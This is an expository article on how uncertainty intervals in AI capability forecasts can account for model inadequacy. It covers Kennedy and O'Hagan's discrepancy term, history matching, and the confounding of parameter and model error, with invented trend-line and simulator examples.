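# Representing model inadequacy in the uncertainty reports of AI capability forecasts

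## What a forecast interval covers and what it leaves out

An AI capability forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or of when they will first be able to do a particular thing. Forecasters make these estimates by surveying experts, extending past trends, or modelling how hardware, money and research effort lead to better systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that models based on computing power put artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for a similar milestone.

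A careful forecast gives a range as well as a central figure. The range usually comes from a model, and every model differs from the thing it models. Statisticians who work with computer simulations call this difference model inadequacy. A published range may or may not allow for it, and readers can't tell which from the range alone.

One common measure of an AI system's capability is its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the AI system on the same tasks, and find the task length at which its success rate falls to the stated rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best-known series of these measurements comes from METR, an organisation that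 evaluates AI models.

In an invented example, a forecaster has the time horizons of nine AI models released at half-year intervals over four years. The horizon doubled every six months, and the trend reaches one hour at the latest release. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the nine values, extends it by two years (four more doublings) and publishes a forecast of 16 hours, with an 80% interval from 8 to 31 hours. What uncertainty does that interval account for?

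### Fitted curves and simulators

The straight line is a fitted curve, a formula that the forecaster picks for its shape and fits to past data, with no mechanism independent of those data. It has two parameters, a level and a slope, and the forecaster can estimate both from the nine points, within limits. The line's straightness is an assumption about the functional form, the family of curves in which the forecaster looks for a good fit, and adjusting the level and slope cannot change it.

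A scaling law is also a fitted curve, relating an AI model's loss or score to its size, training data or compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. In a typical scaling law, the loss falls as a power of compute towards some floor, and researchers estimate the exponent and the floor from a series of small training runs. They can then extend the curve to predict the loss of a run larger than any they have done. The exponent and the floor are the curve's parameters, and the power law is its form.

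A simulator computes outcomes from assumed mechanisms and inputs. National Academies Press' *Model Validation and Prediction* describes a very simple one that computes how long a ball dropped from a tower takes to land, given gravity and air resistance. Its parameters are the strength of gravity and a friction coefficient, and measured drops narrow the plausible values of both. A simulator of AI progress would have rules for how researchers and compute combine to produce better algorithms. People can debate such rules, and sometimes test them, separately from the forecast they produce, which is impossible with a trend line.

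This is the main reason to bother with simulators when forecasting far ahead. Berger and Smith (2018), in *On the Statistical Formalism of Uncertainty Quantification*, observe that one cannot typically extend a statistical model outside the range of its data, and that people hope a simulator will help them do so. The hope is sound only if the simulator's error outside the data follows from its error inside, and they think it far from obvious that it does. (Berger is the more optimistic of the two about the formal methods; Smith is a sceptic.)

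### The interval around the line

Two different intervals can go around the forecaster's line. A confidence interval for the fit concerns the line itself, and how far it might lie from the one that unlimited data would give. A prediction interval concerns a new observation, here the measured horizon of an AI model that does not exist yet, which will scatter around the line as the old ones did. If σ is the standard deviation of that scatter, the two standard errors at date t are

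$$s_{\text{line}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{S}}, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{S}}$$

where n is the number of AI models in the fit, t̄ is their average release date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from that average. In the invented forecast σ is half a doubling, n is 9, S is 15 and the target date lies four years from the average. The standard errors come to 0.54 doublings for the line and 0.74 for a new model. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to either side (if one treats σ as known), so it runs from 10 to 26 hours for the line and from 8 to 31 hours for a new model. The forecaster published the wider one, correctly, since the claim is about a future system and not about a line.

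The (t − t̄)² term widens the interval as the target date moves away from the middle of the series, where the standard error of the line is only 0.17 doublings. This accounts for the way a small error in the slope grows with distance, but the formula has no term for the chance that the trend stops being linear.

The falling-ball example shows that interpolation and extrapolation are harder to tell apart when there is more than one input. The experimenters have dropped a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball from heights of up to 60 metres, and want to predict how long a softball would take to land from 100 metres. The height is clearly an extrapolation. The ball might not be, since a softball is within the range of the other three in size and density. But it also differs from them in other ways, such as the smoothness of its surface, which the equations don't include. National Academies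 Press treats how to widen the interval for this as an open question. Similarly, a new AI model can be well inside the range of earlier models on compute but outside it on training method.

The forecaster measured σ on the same nine points used to fit the line, so it is an in-sample error. Such errors tend to be too small because fitting pulls the line towards whatever noise the points contain. A formula with nine free parameters could pass through all nine points and show no error. In a held-out test, the forecaster instead withholds some of the data from the fit and checks the predictions against them. When the withheld data are the latest, the test is called a backtest. Fitting the first six AI models and predicting the last three would give the forecaster some evidence about extrapolating over a year and a half, during a period when the trend happened to hold.

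### Six sources of uncertainty

*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) provides the standard list of reasons a forecast can differ from the outcome. It describes six sources of uncertainty for people who run large simulators (one of its examples is a radiation release at Tomsk), and these apply fairly well to AI forecasting.

**Parameter uncertainty** means not knowing the right values for the model's parameters. In the invented forecast, the 80% interval for the doubling time runs from about 5.5 to 6.5 months.

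**Model inadequacy** is the difference between reality and the model's output at the best values of its parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan originally defined it as the difference between the true mean of the real process and the model's output at the "true" inputs, in wording that UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* reprints. They also ask what "true" can mean if no inputs give perfect predictions, which is why the definition here uses "best". For example, a straight trend line has this problem if progress slows as investment runs short, or speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research.

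**Residual variability** is the scatter of the real process when all the conditions in the model stay the same. According to NIST, the US standards institute, a sign of it is that repeated observations under one fixed condition yield different results. For example, two training runs with the same recipe but different random seeds will end with somewhat different scores. Some of this scatter is chance, and some comes from conditions that nobody thought to put in the model.

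**Parametric variability** arises when the model has an input for some condition but the forecaster leaves its value open. A forecast for "the best model of 2028" that does not fix training compute has to average over the compute budgets developers might choose. Unlike a parameter, the budget has no single correct value that could be found even in principle, because it varies from one developer to the next.

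**Observation error** is error in measuring the outcome. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, some with faulty answer keys, and a time horizon may depend on a few long tasks. The term can occasionally be left out, and *Inverse uncertainty quantification of a mechanical model of arterial tissue* (2022) omits it because its data are the output of another simulation. AI forecasters have to keep it because they work with measured scores.

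**Code uncertainty** is uncertainty about what a simulator would produce at settings where nobody has run it. If each run is slow, researchers run the simulator at a few settings and estimate the rest with an emulator, a fast statistical approximation. Volodina and Challenor (2021), in *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility*, do this for a simple function with six runs. Their interval has zero width at the six points and widens between them, and the true function falls outside it near the ends of the range. Code uncertainty is the least troublesome source for most AI forecasts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021) notes that it is zero when one runs the original model instead of an emulator. Forecasters who use a trend line can do that, since they can evaluate the line at any date. Code uncertainty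 would matter for a simulation of the AI industry so slow that its builders could run it only a few hundred times.

Other inventories differ slightly. *Uncertainty and variability in computational and mathematical models of cardiac physiology* has a separate entry for using a model beyond the range of the data it was built on, which would mostly fall under model inadequacy in Kennedy and O'Hagan's scheme. All six sources are also defined on the assumption that the forecaster knows what quantity is being forecast, which is doubtful for general AI. Sarma and colleagues report that the same researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also report that changes of framing within one definition can move estimates by ten to fifteen years.

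### What more data can shrink

Volodina and Challenor divide uncertainty into a part that comes from the variability of the system itself, which no further data will reduce, and a part that comes from limited knowledge, which better knowledge can reduce. Model inadequacy belongs to the second part, so one might expect more data to wear it down. More data of the same kind will not, as a change to the invented forecast shows. Let the forecaster have four AI models at each release date instead of one, and then an unlimited number. The 80% intervals, in hours, become:

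| AI models in the fit | The line itself | A new AI model | A new AI model, with a discrepancy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 to 26 | 8 to 31 | 5 to 48 |
| 36 | 13 to 20 | 10 to 27 | 6 to 44 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 10 to 25 | 6 to 43 |

Parameter uncertainty disappears in the limit, and the interval for the line closes to a point. The interval for a new AI model stops at 10 to 25 hours, because the new model brings its own residual variability and observation error with it. (A longer test would reduce the observation error, but that means more tasks for each model rather than more models.)

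Now suppose that from the latest release onwards the horizon doubles once a year instead of twice. Two years later the typical AI model has a horizon of 4 hours, which falls below the interval for a new model in every row. Extra data make the miss worse by raising the lower end of the interval from 8 hours to 10. No amount of these data could have revealed the slowdown, because they all come from before it began.

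If the bend had come in the second year of the series, more data would have helped a great deal, because the forecaster would have seen the misfit and chosen another formula. Ordinary statistical practice relies on this kind of correction. As Berger and Smith describe it, statisticians find out where a model is inadequate, use a better one, and then treat the structural error as mostly gone. That is reasonable when new observations keep arriving from the region of interest, but a forecast two years ahead is made two years before those observations exist.

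### Conditional and total intervals

The published range of 8 to 31 hours is therefore a conditional interval, valid only if the model's form is right. A total interval also allows for model inadequacy. The last column of the table gives a crude total interval. To calculate it, the forecaster adds a discrepancy term δ, an uncertain quantity that represents the model's error, and gives it a standard deviation of one doubling at two years out. The variances of independent errors add, so with nine AI models the standard error rises from 0.74 to √(0.74² + 1²) = 1.24 doublings.

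The wider interval, 5 to 48 hours, still narrowly misses the 4 hours of the slowdown. A more awkward problem is that the one doubling, which accounts for about two thirds of the total variance, is a judgement and does not come from the nine data points. Leaving the term out is also a judgement, since it amounts to setting δ to zero.

Leaving out the discrepancy term can also distort how the model's parameters are fitted, before any forecast is made. According to *Why Model Discrepancy?*, a page in the manual for the mogp-emulator software package, neglecting the term makes all later statements conditional on a perfect model. It also leads the analyst to trust the match between model and data too much, and so to overfit the parameters. The forecast is then overconfident both because it ignores model discrepancy and because it understates parameter uncertainty.

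A conditional interval is a valid answer to a narrower question: how much the output could vary if the model were right. It becomes harmful when a reader mistakes it for the uncertainty about the real world. Berger and Smith ask only that modellers make clear whether the uncertainty they report concerns the real world or the next run of the model.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Kennedy and O'Hagan use "calibration" in their paper's title to mean parameter fitting, which is adjusting a model's unknown parameters until its output fits the observations. They complain that modellers commonly search for the best-fitting values and then predict as if those values were known, which leaves even the parameter uncertainty out of the forecast.

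People who score forecasts also use "calibration" to mean a match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. For intervals, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, which should be 80% for 80% intervals. A model can be calibrated in the parameter-fitting sense and still have poor coverage. The invented trend line fits its nine points well but misses after the slowdown, so "calibrated to historical data" is no evidence that a forecast's interval is wide enough.

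Checking an interval's coverage requires many outcomes. National Academies Press reports that 90% of daily maximum temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma, fell within 6°F of the US National Weather Service's next-day forecast. Predicting that tomorrow will be like today needed a margin of 14°F for the same coverage. Margins like these are calculated from past forecast errors, so they include the effect of model inadequacy along with other sources of error, and nobody has to estimate it separately.

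Berger and Smith call such problems weather-like, and contrast them with climate-like problems, in which the lead time is long compared with the lifetime of a model or even of a modeller. Long-range AI forecasts are climate-like. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration, in the sense of matching stated probabilities to observed frequencies, among the field's main weaknesses. A forecaster could build a record from forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, which do resolve, but errors one year ahead are weak evidence about errors ten years ahead.

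## The discrepancy term in simulator forecasts

Without a long record of past errors, a forecaster has to represent model inadequacy explicitly in the forecast. The standard method for simulators, from Kennedy and O'Hagan, adds a term for the simulator's error to the equation that links simulator and data. The forecaster infers this term together with the simulator's parameters. Including it corrects the forecast for errors that past data have revealed and widens the interval to allow for errors that may remain.

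### The equation

The equation is

$$z_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here z_i is the i-th observation, and x_i describes the conditions under which it was made, such as the date or the amount of training compute. The simulator's output under conditions x with parameter values θ is η(x, θ). The discrepancy term δ(x) is the simulator's error under those conditions. The terms before ε sum to the true mean of the real process, so ε covers both observation error and residual variability. Modellers usually take ε to be normal with mean zero and variance σ². The multiplier ρ rescales the simulator's output. Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration* reports that most later papers set ρ to 1.

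*The ball-drop model*, from a Nuclear TALENT course for nuclear physicists, gives the example of a 1 kg ball falling from a 60-metre tower, with a simulator that ignores air resistance. With gravity at its true value of 9.8 m/s², the simulator predicts a height of 55.1 metres after one second. Under the example's drag law the real ball is at 56.7 metres, so the discrepancy δ is 1.6 metres. At half a second δ is only 0.16 metres, because the ball is still slow and meets little drag. Lowering the value of gravity in the simulator reduces the error, but no single value removes it at both times.

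### The best input

The size of δ depends on the parameter values used to run the simulator. By definition these are the best values, which mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term* calls the "best input", but "best" can mean more than one thing. For the falling ball, it could mean the true gravity of 9.8, or it could mean 6.5, the value that makes the simulator match the real height at one second and so makes δ zero at that moment. A physicist measuring gravity wants the true value. For a parameter with no independent physical meaning, such as an exponent for how quickly new ideas get harder to find, only the best-fitting value is available.

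Sung and Tuo describe one way to define the "best-fitting" θ, as the value that minimises the squared gap between simulator and reality, summed over the whole range of conditions. The best-fitting θ then depends on the range. To match the ball's height at three seconds instead of one, the simulator would need a gravity of 2.9. A forecaster would want the range to include the future, where there are no data yet.

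Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, object to the idea of a single best input. It implies that one run, at that input, contains all the information the simulator can provide about the real system, which they think is unlikely in practice. Runs at other settings show how the output responds when an input changes, and the output of a more carefully built simulator would probably respond similarly, though at a somewhat different rate.

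### What the prior on δ claims

Since δ is an unknown function, the modeller needs a probability distribution over functions. Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process, in which the values of δ at any set of conditions are jointly normal, and a covariance function determines how closely they move together. A common choice is

$$\text{Cov}[\delta(x),\delta(x')] = \tau^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

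The mean is usually zero, meaning the modeller has no view on whether the simulator runs high or low. The standard deviation τ reflects how large the modeller expects the error to be. Before seeing data, the modeller is 80% sure that the simulator at its best input is off by less than 1.28τ. The length scale ℓ reflects how long the modeller expects an error to persist. Errors a distance ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. If x is the date, a short length scale describes a simulator that soon swings from too high to too low, and a long one describes a bias that lasts for years.

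A constant τ also implies that the simulator is equally reliable everywhere, which is an odd assumption for a forecast. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks* avoids this with a covariance function that multiplies the exponential by (xx′)^r, so that the standard deviation of δ grows in proportion to x^r. Suppose x counts years past the latest data, r is 1, and the constant of proportionality is half a doubling. The standard deviation is then one doubling at two years, as in the invented trend forecast, and two doublings at four. For the falling ball, this kind of prior reflects the fact that a simulator without drag is most accurate while the ball is slow.

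The numbers in the prior come from experts, data or both. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* page describes a simulator of galaxy formation whose users compared 11 outputs (counts of young and old galaxies at several brightnesses) with observations. They reduced the prior on the discrepancy to three numbers: an overall variance, a correlation among galaxies of the same age group, and a correlation between the age groups. A cosmologist first gave specific values for these numbers and later gave ranges. Eleven observations can do little to correct these judgements. By contrast, a study of spot welding had ten repeat welds at each of 12 combinations of load, current and sheet thickness. Repeat welds share the same δ and differ only in ε, so the data can separate the two. AI progress is more like the galaxy example because it has one history and few observations.

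### Fitting and forecasting

Under these assumptions the misfits between data and simulator, z_i − η(x_i, θ), are jointly normal with mean zero. Their covariance matrix is K + σ²I, where K holds the covariances of δ between the observed conditions and I is the identity matrix. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is therefore

$$L \propto |K+\sigma^2 I|^{-1/2}\exp\left\{-\tfrac12\,(z-\eta(\theta))^{\mathsf T}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(z-\eta(\theta))\right\}$$

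Without K, this is ordinary least squares. Including K makes a long run of misfits in one direction less improbable, so the fit adjusts θ less to remove it.

The modeller puts prior distributions on θ, τ, ℓ and σ, and a sampling algorithm draws from their joint posterior, the distribution that takes the data into account. If the simulator is slow, an emulator stands in for η. For each draw, the forecast of the true process at new conditions x has mean and variance

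$$m(x)=\eta(x,\theta)+k^{\mathsf T}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(z-\eta(\theta)),\qquad v(x)=\tau^2-k^{\mathsf T}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k$$

where k lists the covariances between δ(x) and δ at the observed conditions. Pooling the forecasts over all the draws gives a total interval. For a new measurement, as opposed to the true mean, one adds σ² to the variance.

In an invented example, a simulator of AI progress with fixed parameters gives a time horizon of one hour at the latest date and 16 hours two years later. The only observation is a measured horizon of two hours at the latest date, so the misfit is one doubling. The modeller sets τ to one doubling and σ to half a doubling. The correction to the forecast is the product of the misfit, the factor τ²/(τ² + σ²) = 0.8, and the correlation between δ at the latest date and δ two years later.

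| Length scale ℓ | Correlation over two years | Correction, in doublings | Central forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16 hours | 7 to 39 hours |
| 2 years | 0.61 | 0.49 | 22 hours | 11 to 47 hours |
| 5 years | 0.92 | 0.74 | 27 hours | 16 to 44 hours |

With the shortest length scale, the simulator's miss doesn't affect the forecast. With the longest, most of the miss carries forward, and the interval narrows because the modeller has in effect already observed much of the future error. The lower end of the interval more than doubles between the top and bottom rows. A single miss is too little evidence to determine which row is right, so the modeller has to use judgement.

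Whatever the length scale, a forecast far enough ahead returns to the simulator's own output, and the standard deviation of δ returns to τ. It never exceeds τ, so a constant τ is a bold assumption for a long-range forecast. The prior matters much less between observations. Sung and Tuo report a proof that the method's predictions converge on the true process as data accumulate, even when the estimates of θ are hard to interpret because a different δ can compensate for a different θ.

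### When the term is left out

Setting δ to zero removes K from the likelihood, so every misfit counts as independent noise. The posterior for θ then narrows with each new observation around the best-fitting value, even if that value fits poorly. The Nuclear TALENT example has three rounds of fitting, first with height data alone, then with velocity data added, and then with acceleration data as well. Without δ, the parameter estimates strayed from the true values and became narrower with each round, whereas the estimates with δ covered the true values throughout.

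The error then carries over into the forecast. If the modeller settles on a gravity of 6.5, which gives the right height at one second, the simulator predicts a height of about 31 metres at three seconds. Under the same drag law, the real ball is at 47 metres. An uncertainty of 0.1 in the estimate of gravity would move the forecast by less than half a metre, so the published interval would be far below the outcome.

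Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, deliberately produced a failure of this kind. They took two published models of the electrical activity of a human heart cell, generated data from one and fitted the other to those data. The models are closely related. Both include the same electrical currents, but five of the currents behave differently. The researchers fitted eight parameters, the strengths of the currents, to five simulated beats at one beat per second.

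The fit was excellent, and the fitted model also passed a held-out test at two beats per second, a common check for models of this type. The researchers then used it to forecast the effect of a drug that blocks 75% of one potassium current. The drug made each electrical pulse somewhat longer in the model that had generated the data, but in the fitted model the cell never returned to its resting voltage. The researchers drew 200 forecasts from the posterior, and the curves were indistinguishable by eye. None of the eight fitted parameters was near its original value, and two were at the lower limit the researchers had set. When they fitted the data-generating model to its own data, they recovered the correct parameters and the correct drug forecast.

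The held-out test missed the problem because doubling the heart rate did little to test the part of the model that was wrong. A backtest of an AI forecast can miss a problem in the same way if the withheld years resemble the fitted ones.

### Fitting in stages and correlated errors

Joint inference is difficult because the emulator and the discrepancy term are both flexible, which can make them hard for the sampling algorithm to distinguish. Some modellers therefore fit the emulator to the simulator runs alone, hold it fixed, and then infer θ and δ from the observations. A cruder procedure fits θ as if δ were zero, then fits δ to the remaining misfits. Lei and colleagues point out that this is often good enough for prediction but may fail far from the data. Because θ is fitted first, it absorbs part of the simulator's error, as the gravity estimate of 6.5 did.

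Another option is to leave the simulator's central forecast alone and change only the assumption about the errors. Misfits would be independent if the simulator were right, but neighbouring ones tend to share a sign if it is wrong. A standard time-series model can represent this by letting each error depend on the previous ones. Correlated misfits carry less information than independent ones, so the posterior for θ becomes wider. For example, if the correlation between adjacent misfits is 0.5 and decays geometrically with the gap between them, nine misfits estimate their average level about as precisely as three or four independent ones would.

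Lei and colleagues compared these treatments on a smaller problem, the current through a single type of ion channel. They generated data from one model of the channel and fitted a simpler one, using a voltage that varied as a sine wave. They then predicted the current under two other voltage patterns, a staircase and a series of heartbeats. The typical (root-mean-square) errors, in picoamperes, were:

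| Treatment of model error | Fitted data | Staircase | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent noise) | 39 | 68 | 60 |
| δ as a function of time | 26 | 109 | 90 |
| δ as a function of voltage and the channel's state | 29 | 77 | 61 |
| Correlated errors | 45 | 105 | 86 |

The δ that depended on time gave the best fit but the worst predictions. It was fitted to the model's errors at each moment of the sine wave, and it applied the same corrections at the same times in other experiments, where nothing special happened at those moments. Beyond the fitted period, no data constrained it, so its interval returned to the width of the prior. The δ that depended on voltage and the channel's state could apply its fitted corrections whenever a similar combination of the two recurred.

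This result is awkward for AI forecasts, where the obvious choice is to make δ a function of the date, because no future date appears in the data. A δ that depended on something like the type of task might transfer better, provided that future tasks were of types already in the data.

Ignoring the discrepancy gave the best central predictions for this model. But when the researchers scored the whole predictive distribution with a measure that penalises confident misses, independent noise came last on the staircase, while correlated errors and the voltage-based δ did best. For a second wrong model of the channel, the voltage-based δ also gave the best central predictions. Every method's intervals were too narrow in parts of the experiments. A discrepancy term therefore seems more dependable for widening an interval than for correcting a forecast, though it can still leave the interval too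 narrow.

Lei and colleagues also suggest putting δ inside the simulator's differential equations instead of adding it to the output. The error then builds up as the simulator runs, which is more realistic when a rule is slightly wrong at every step, but inference becomes much harder to compute.

### History matching

History matching drops the search for the best parameter values and only rules out the bad ones. For each candidate θ, the modeller computes an implausibility

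$$I(\theta)=\frac{\left|\,z-\text{E}[\eta(\theta)]-\text{E}[\delta]\,\right|}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[\eta(\theta)]+\text{Var}[\delta]+\text{Var}[\varepsilon]}}$$

and discards θ if the result is above a threshold, usually 3. The first variance is the code uncertainty, present only with an emulator. The threshold comes from a theorem that for any continuous distribution with a single peak, at least 95% of the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean. When there are several observations, Goldstein and colleagues take the largest implausibility among them, so one bad miss is enough to discard a candidate. Sung and Tuo give a version that combines all the misfits in one sum and takes account of their correlations.

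The stated discrepancy determines how many settings are kept. Suppose the simulator of AI progress gives a horizon of four hours at some setting and the measured horizon is one hour, a misfit of two doublings. With the same standard deviations as before (one doubling for δ and half a doubling for ε), the implausibility is 2/√1.25 = 1.8, and the setting is kept. With δ set to zero, it is 2/0.5 = 4, and the setting is discarded. In general, allowing for this discrepancy raises the error needed to discard a setting from a factor of about three to a factor of about ten.

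History matching needs only means and variances, and it can end with no settings left, which would mean that the simulator is worse than the modeller had allowed. A joint fit would still return a posterior in that situation, with no sign of the problem. However, history matching does not assign probabilities to the settings that survive. When Lei and colleagues loosened their heart-cell fit in a similar way, 1,079 parameter sets matched the data reasonably well. The sets' forecasts of the drug's effect covered a wide range that included the truth, but only 70 sets forecast it well, and the fitted data gave no way to identify them.

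### Internal and external discrepancy

All of these methods need a size for δ. Goldstein and colleagues propose to measure as much of it as possible by experimenting on the simulator. They call this part internal discrepancy, and it comes from choices the modellers made when building the simulator. To assess it, they change those choices and see how far the output moves. For example, they let a fixed parameter drift over time, vary the starting conditions, add a little noise at every step or use a more accurate equation solver. External discrepancy is everything these experiments don't measure. It includes the effects of processes that the modellers knowingly left out, processes that nobody has thought of, and effects that could have been measured by experiment but that nobody had time to test.

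Their demonstration uses a textbook simulator of predators and prey, whose populations rise and fall in cycles. The "real" data came from a more complicated version, with random births and deaths, slightly different starting populations and reaction rates that drifted with time. They ran the simulator at 750 parameter settings, and 60 remained plausible after a first round of history matching that assumed a deliberately large discrepancy of 15% of the output.

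They measured the internal discrepancy at each of the 60 settings. They drew the starting populations from normal distributions around the usual 2,000 prey and 800 predators, with a standard deviation of 40, and varied the rates in a gentle cycle. They did 50 runs with only the starting populations varied, 50 with only the rates varied and 200 with both. The starting populations accounted for most of the spread early on, but the changing rates sometimes accounted for more later. They then added an external discrepancy of 2% of the output to the internal discrepancy. The total was well below the original 15% at the setting they examined most closely, so they hadn't wrongly ruled out any settings by using that generous first guess.

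The experiments also show how errors at different times are correlated. In the invented AI forecast, the correlation between the present error and the error two years ahead was a guess, set by the choice of length scale. Here the researchers could calculate the correlation between errors from the 200 runs, since a change that shifts the first population peak also shifts the second. They used the simulator's error at the first peak to correct its forecast of the second. The corrected forecasts were closer to the actual second peak and much less uncertain.

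The test was favourable because the researchers had created the real system themselves, and their experiments varied starting populations and rates, two of the things they knew were different in it. They did take care not to build the truth into the experiments. The real rates followed a different curve, and both real starting populations were 90 below the simulator's, more than two of the standard deviations they had allowed. But modellers of an actual system have to guess what to vary. The researchers called their 2% for external discrepancy "nominal", and no number of simulator runs could have improved it. For a simulator of AI progress, the external part would include any change in how AI research works that its builders hadn't foreseen, and that could easily be the larger part of δ.

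## Why data cannot separate parameter error from model error

Experiments on a simulator can measure part of its discrepancy, and observations of the real system can settle only part of the rest. An observation shows how far the simulator is from reality at a given parameter setting, but the gap could come from a wrong parameter value or from a flaw in the model. Statisticians call this confounding, and they call the parameters non-identifiable when no amount of data would resolve it.

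### The proof

Write ζ(x) for the true mean of the real process under conditions x, which the basic equation (with ρ set to 1) splits into η(x, θ) and δ(x). Wong, Storlie and Lee (2015), in *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration*, show in two lines that the split is arbitrary. Pick any parameter values θ and define the discrepancy as whatever is left over:

$$\delta_\theta(x) = \zeta(x) - \eta(x,\theta)$$

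$$\eta(x,\theta) + \delta_\theta(x) = \zeta(x)\quad\text{for every } x$$

Every θ therefore has a δ that makes the fit perfect, and all these pairs give the observations the same probability distribution. Unlimited observations would determine ζ over the range they cover, but not θ.

A Bayesian analysis still returns a posterior for θ, because the priors on θ and δ make some pairs more probable than others. Wong and colleagues object that θ and δ then have no unique definition, so it is unclear what a stated uncertainty about either one refers to. mogp-emulator treats this as less of a problem and describes δ as a useful tool for representing the gap, with no "true" value of its own.

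Suppose AI progress has been slower than a simulator's output. The modeller can raise the parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find, or leave it alone and attribute the shortfall to something outside the simulator, such as a shortage of training data. Both accounts match the record, but they give different forecasts if the shortage is about to end. (Fitted trends have the same problem.)

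### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the confounding in a deliberately trivial example, and O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives a table of results for it. A machine turns effort x into work. In the simulator, work is proportional to effort, η(x, β) = βx. The real machine loses some of the effort to friction:

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

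The parameter β has a physical meaning. It is the machine's efficiency when effort is low and friction hardly matters, so its true value is the slope of the real curve at the origin, 0.65. O'Hagan generated noisy observations at evenly spaced efforts and fitted β with δ set to zero, which amounts to linear regression through the origin. The estimates, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
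|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 observations between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is more than six standard deviations below the true value. The value the estimates settle on depends on where the data lie. One sample gave an estimate close to 0.65, but that was luck, since the larger sample from the same range gave 0.611.

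The analyst would have trouble noticing the misfit, because between 0.1 and 4 the fitted line is never more than 0.12 from the real curve, while the standard deviations in the table imply noise of about 0.25 in each observation. O'Hagan says that even in this example it takes a lot of data to see any curvature.

At an effort of 6, the fitted model predicts 6 × 0.571 = 3.43 units of work, but the real machine does 3.0. The standard deviation from parameter uncertainty is 6 × 0.012 = 0.07, so the prediction is off by about six standard deviations. Even within the range of the data, at an effort of 1.5, the model predicts 0.86 and the real value is 0.91, a difference of nearly three standard deviations.

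Knowing the true efficiency would have made the forecast worse. With β = 0.65, the simulator predicts 3.9 at an effort of 6, an error about twice as large as with the biased estimate, which had partly compensated for the missing friction. *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) describes another falling ball simulated without drag, where the true gravity is 10. Setting gravity to 6 and slightly raising the starting speed fits the first unit of time better than the true values do, and also gives a better forecast. By time 2, according to the paper's equations, the real ball has fallen 11.4 units, while the simulation predicts 15 with the better-fitting values and 22 with the true ones. Correct parameters improve a forecast only if something else corrects the model's error.

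O'Hagan's other example resembles a common forecasting problem, predicting when a rise will end. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has the right general shape, a rise followed by a fall, but the wrong formula for the cooling. With 91 observations from each of three periods, and δ again set to zero, the estimates were:

| Period observed | Time of peak | Peak temperature |
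|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 5.00 (0.47) | 19.4 (1.6) |
| 0.2 to 2 | 3.61 (0.13) | 14.8 (0.4) |
| 0.4 to 4 | 2.52 (0.04) | 11.9 (0.1) |
| Reality | 2.24 | 12.2 |

An analyst who stopped observing at time 1 would estimate the peak time at more than twice its true value, with a standard deviation of less than a tenth of the estimate. Observing the peak makes this estimate much more accurate, but it is still seven standard deviations from the true value. The estimate of the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, gets worse as the observation period lengthens, rising from 10.6 to 11.1 to 12.8.

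### A discrepancy term with mean zero

With Kennedy and O'Hagan's zero-mean Gaussian process for δ, the posterior for β is much wider, and further data no longer narrow it around a wrong value. However, the posterior still misses 0.65. Three of the pairs that fit perfectly show why:

| β | δ at effort 1 | δ at effort 2 | δ at effort 4 | δ needed at effort 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
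| 0.57 | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| 0.65 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.43 | −0.90 |

A prior with mean zero and the same variance everywhere gives more probability to a δ that stays small and changes sign, like the one for 0.57, than to a δ that starts near zero and grows steadily more negative. Friction produces the second pattern. Plumlee cites a proof by Tuo and Wu that the most probable θ still depends on the prior for δ even with a very large number of observations.

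Predictions inside the data don't suffer from this, because at an effort of 1.5 every pair in the table adds up to the same 0.91. At an effort of 6 the pairs no longer have to agree, and with no data nearby the central forecast returns towards βx. For the three values of β that means 3.0, 3.4 and 3.9. (The value furthest from the truth gives exactly the right forecast, by coincidence.)

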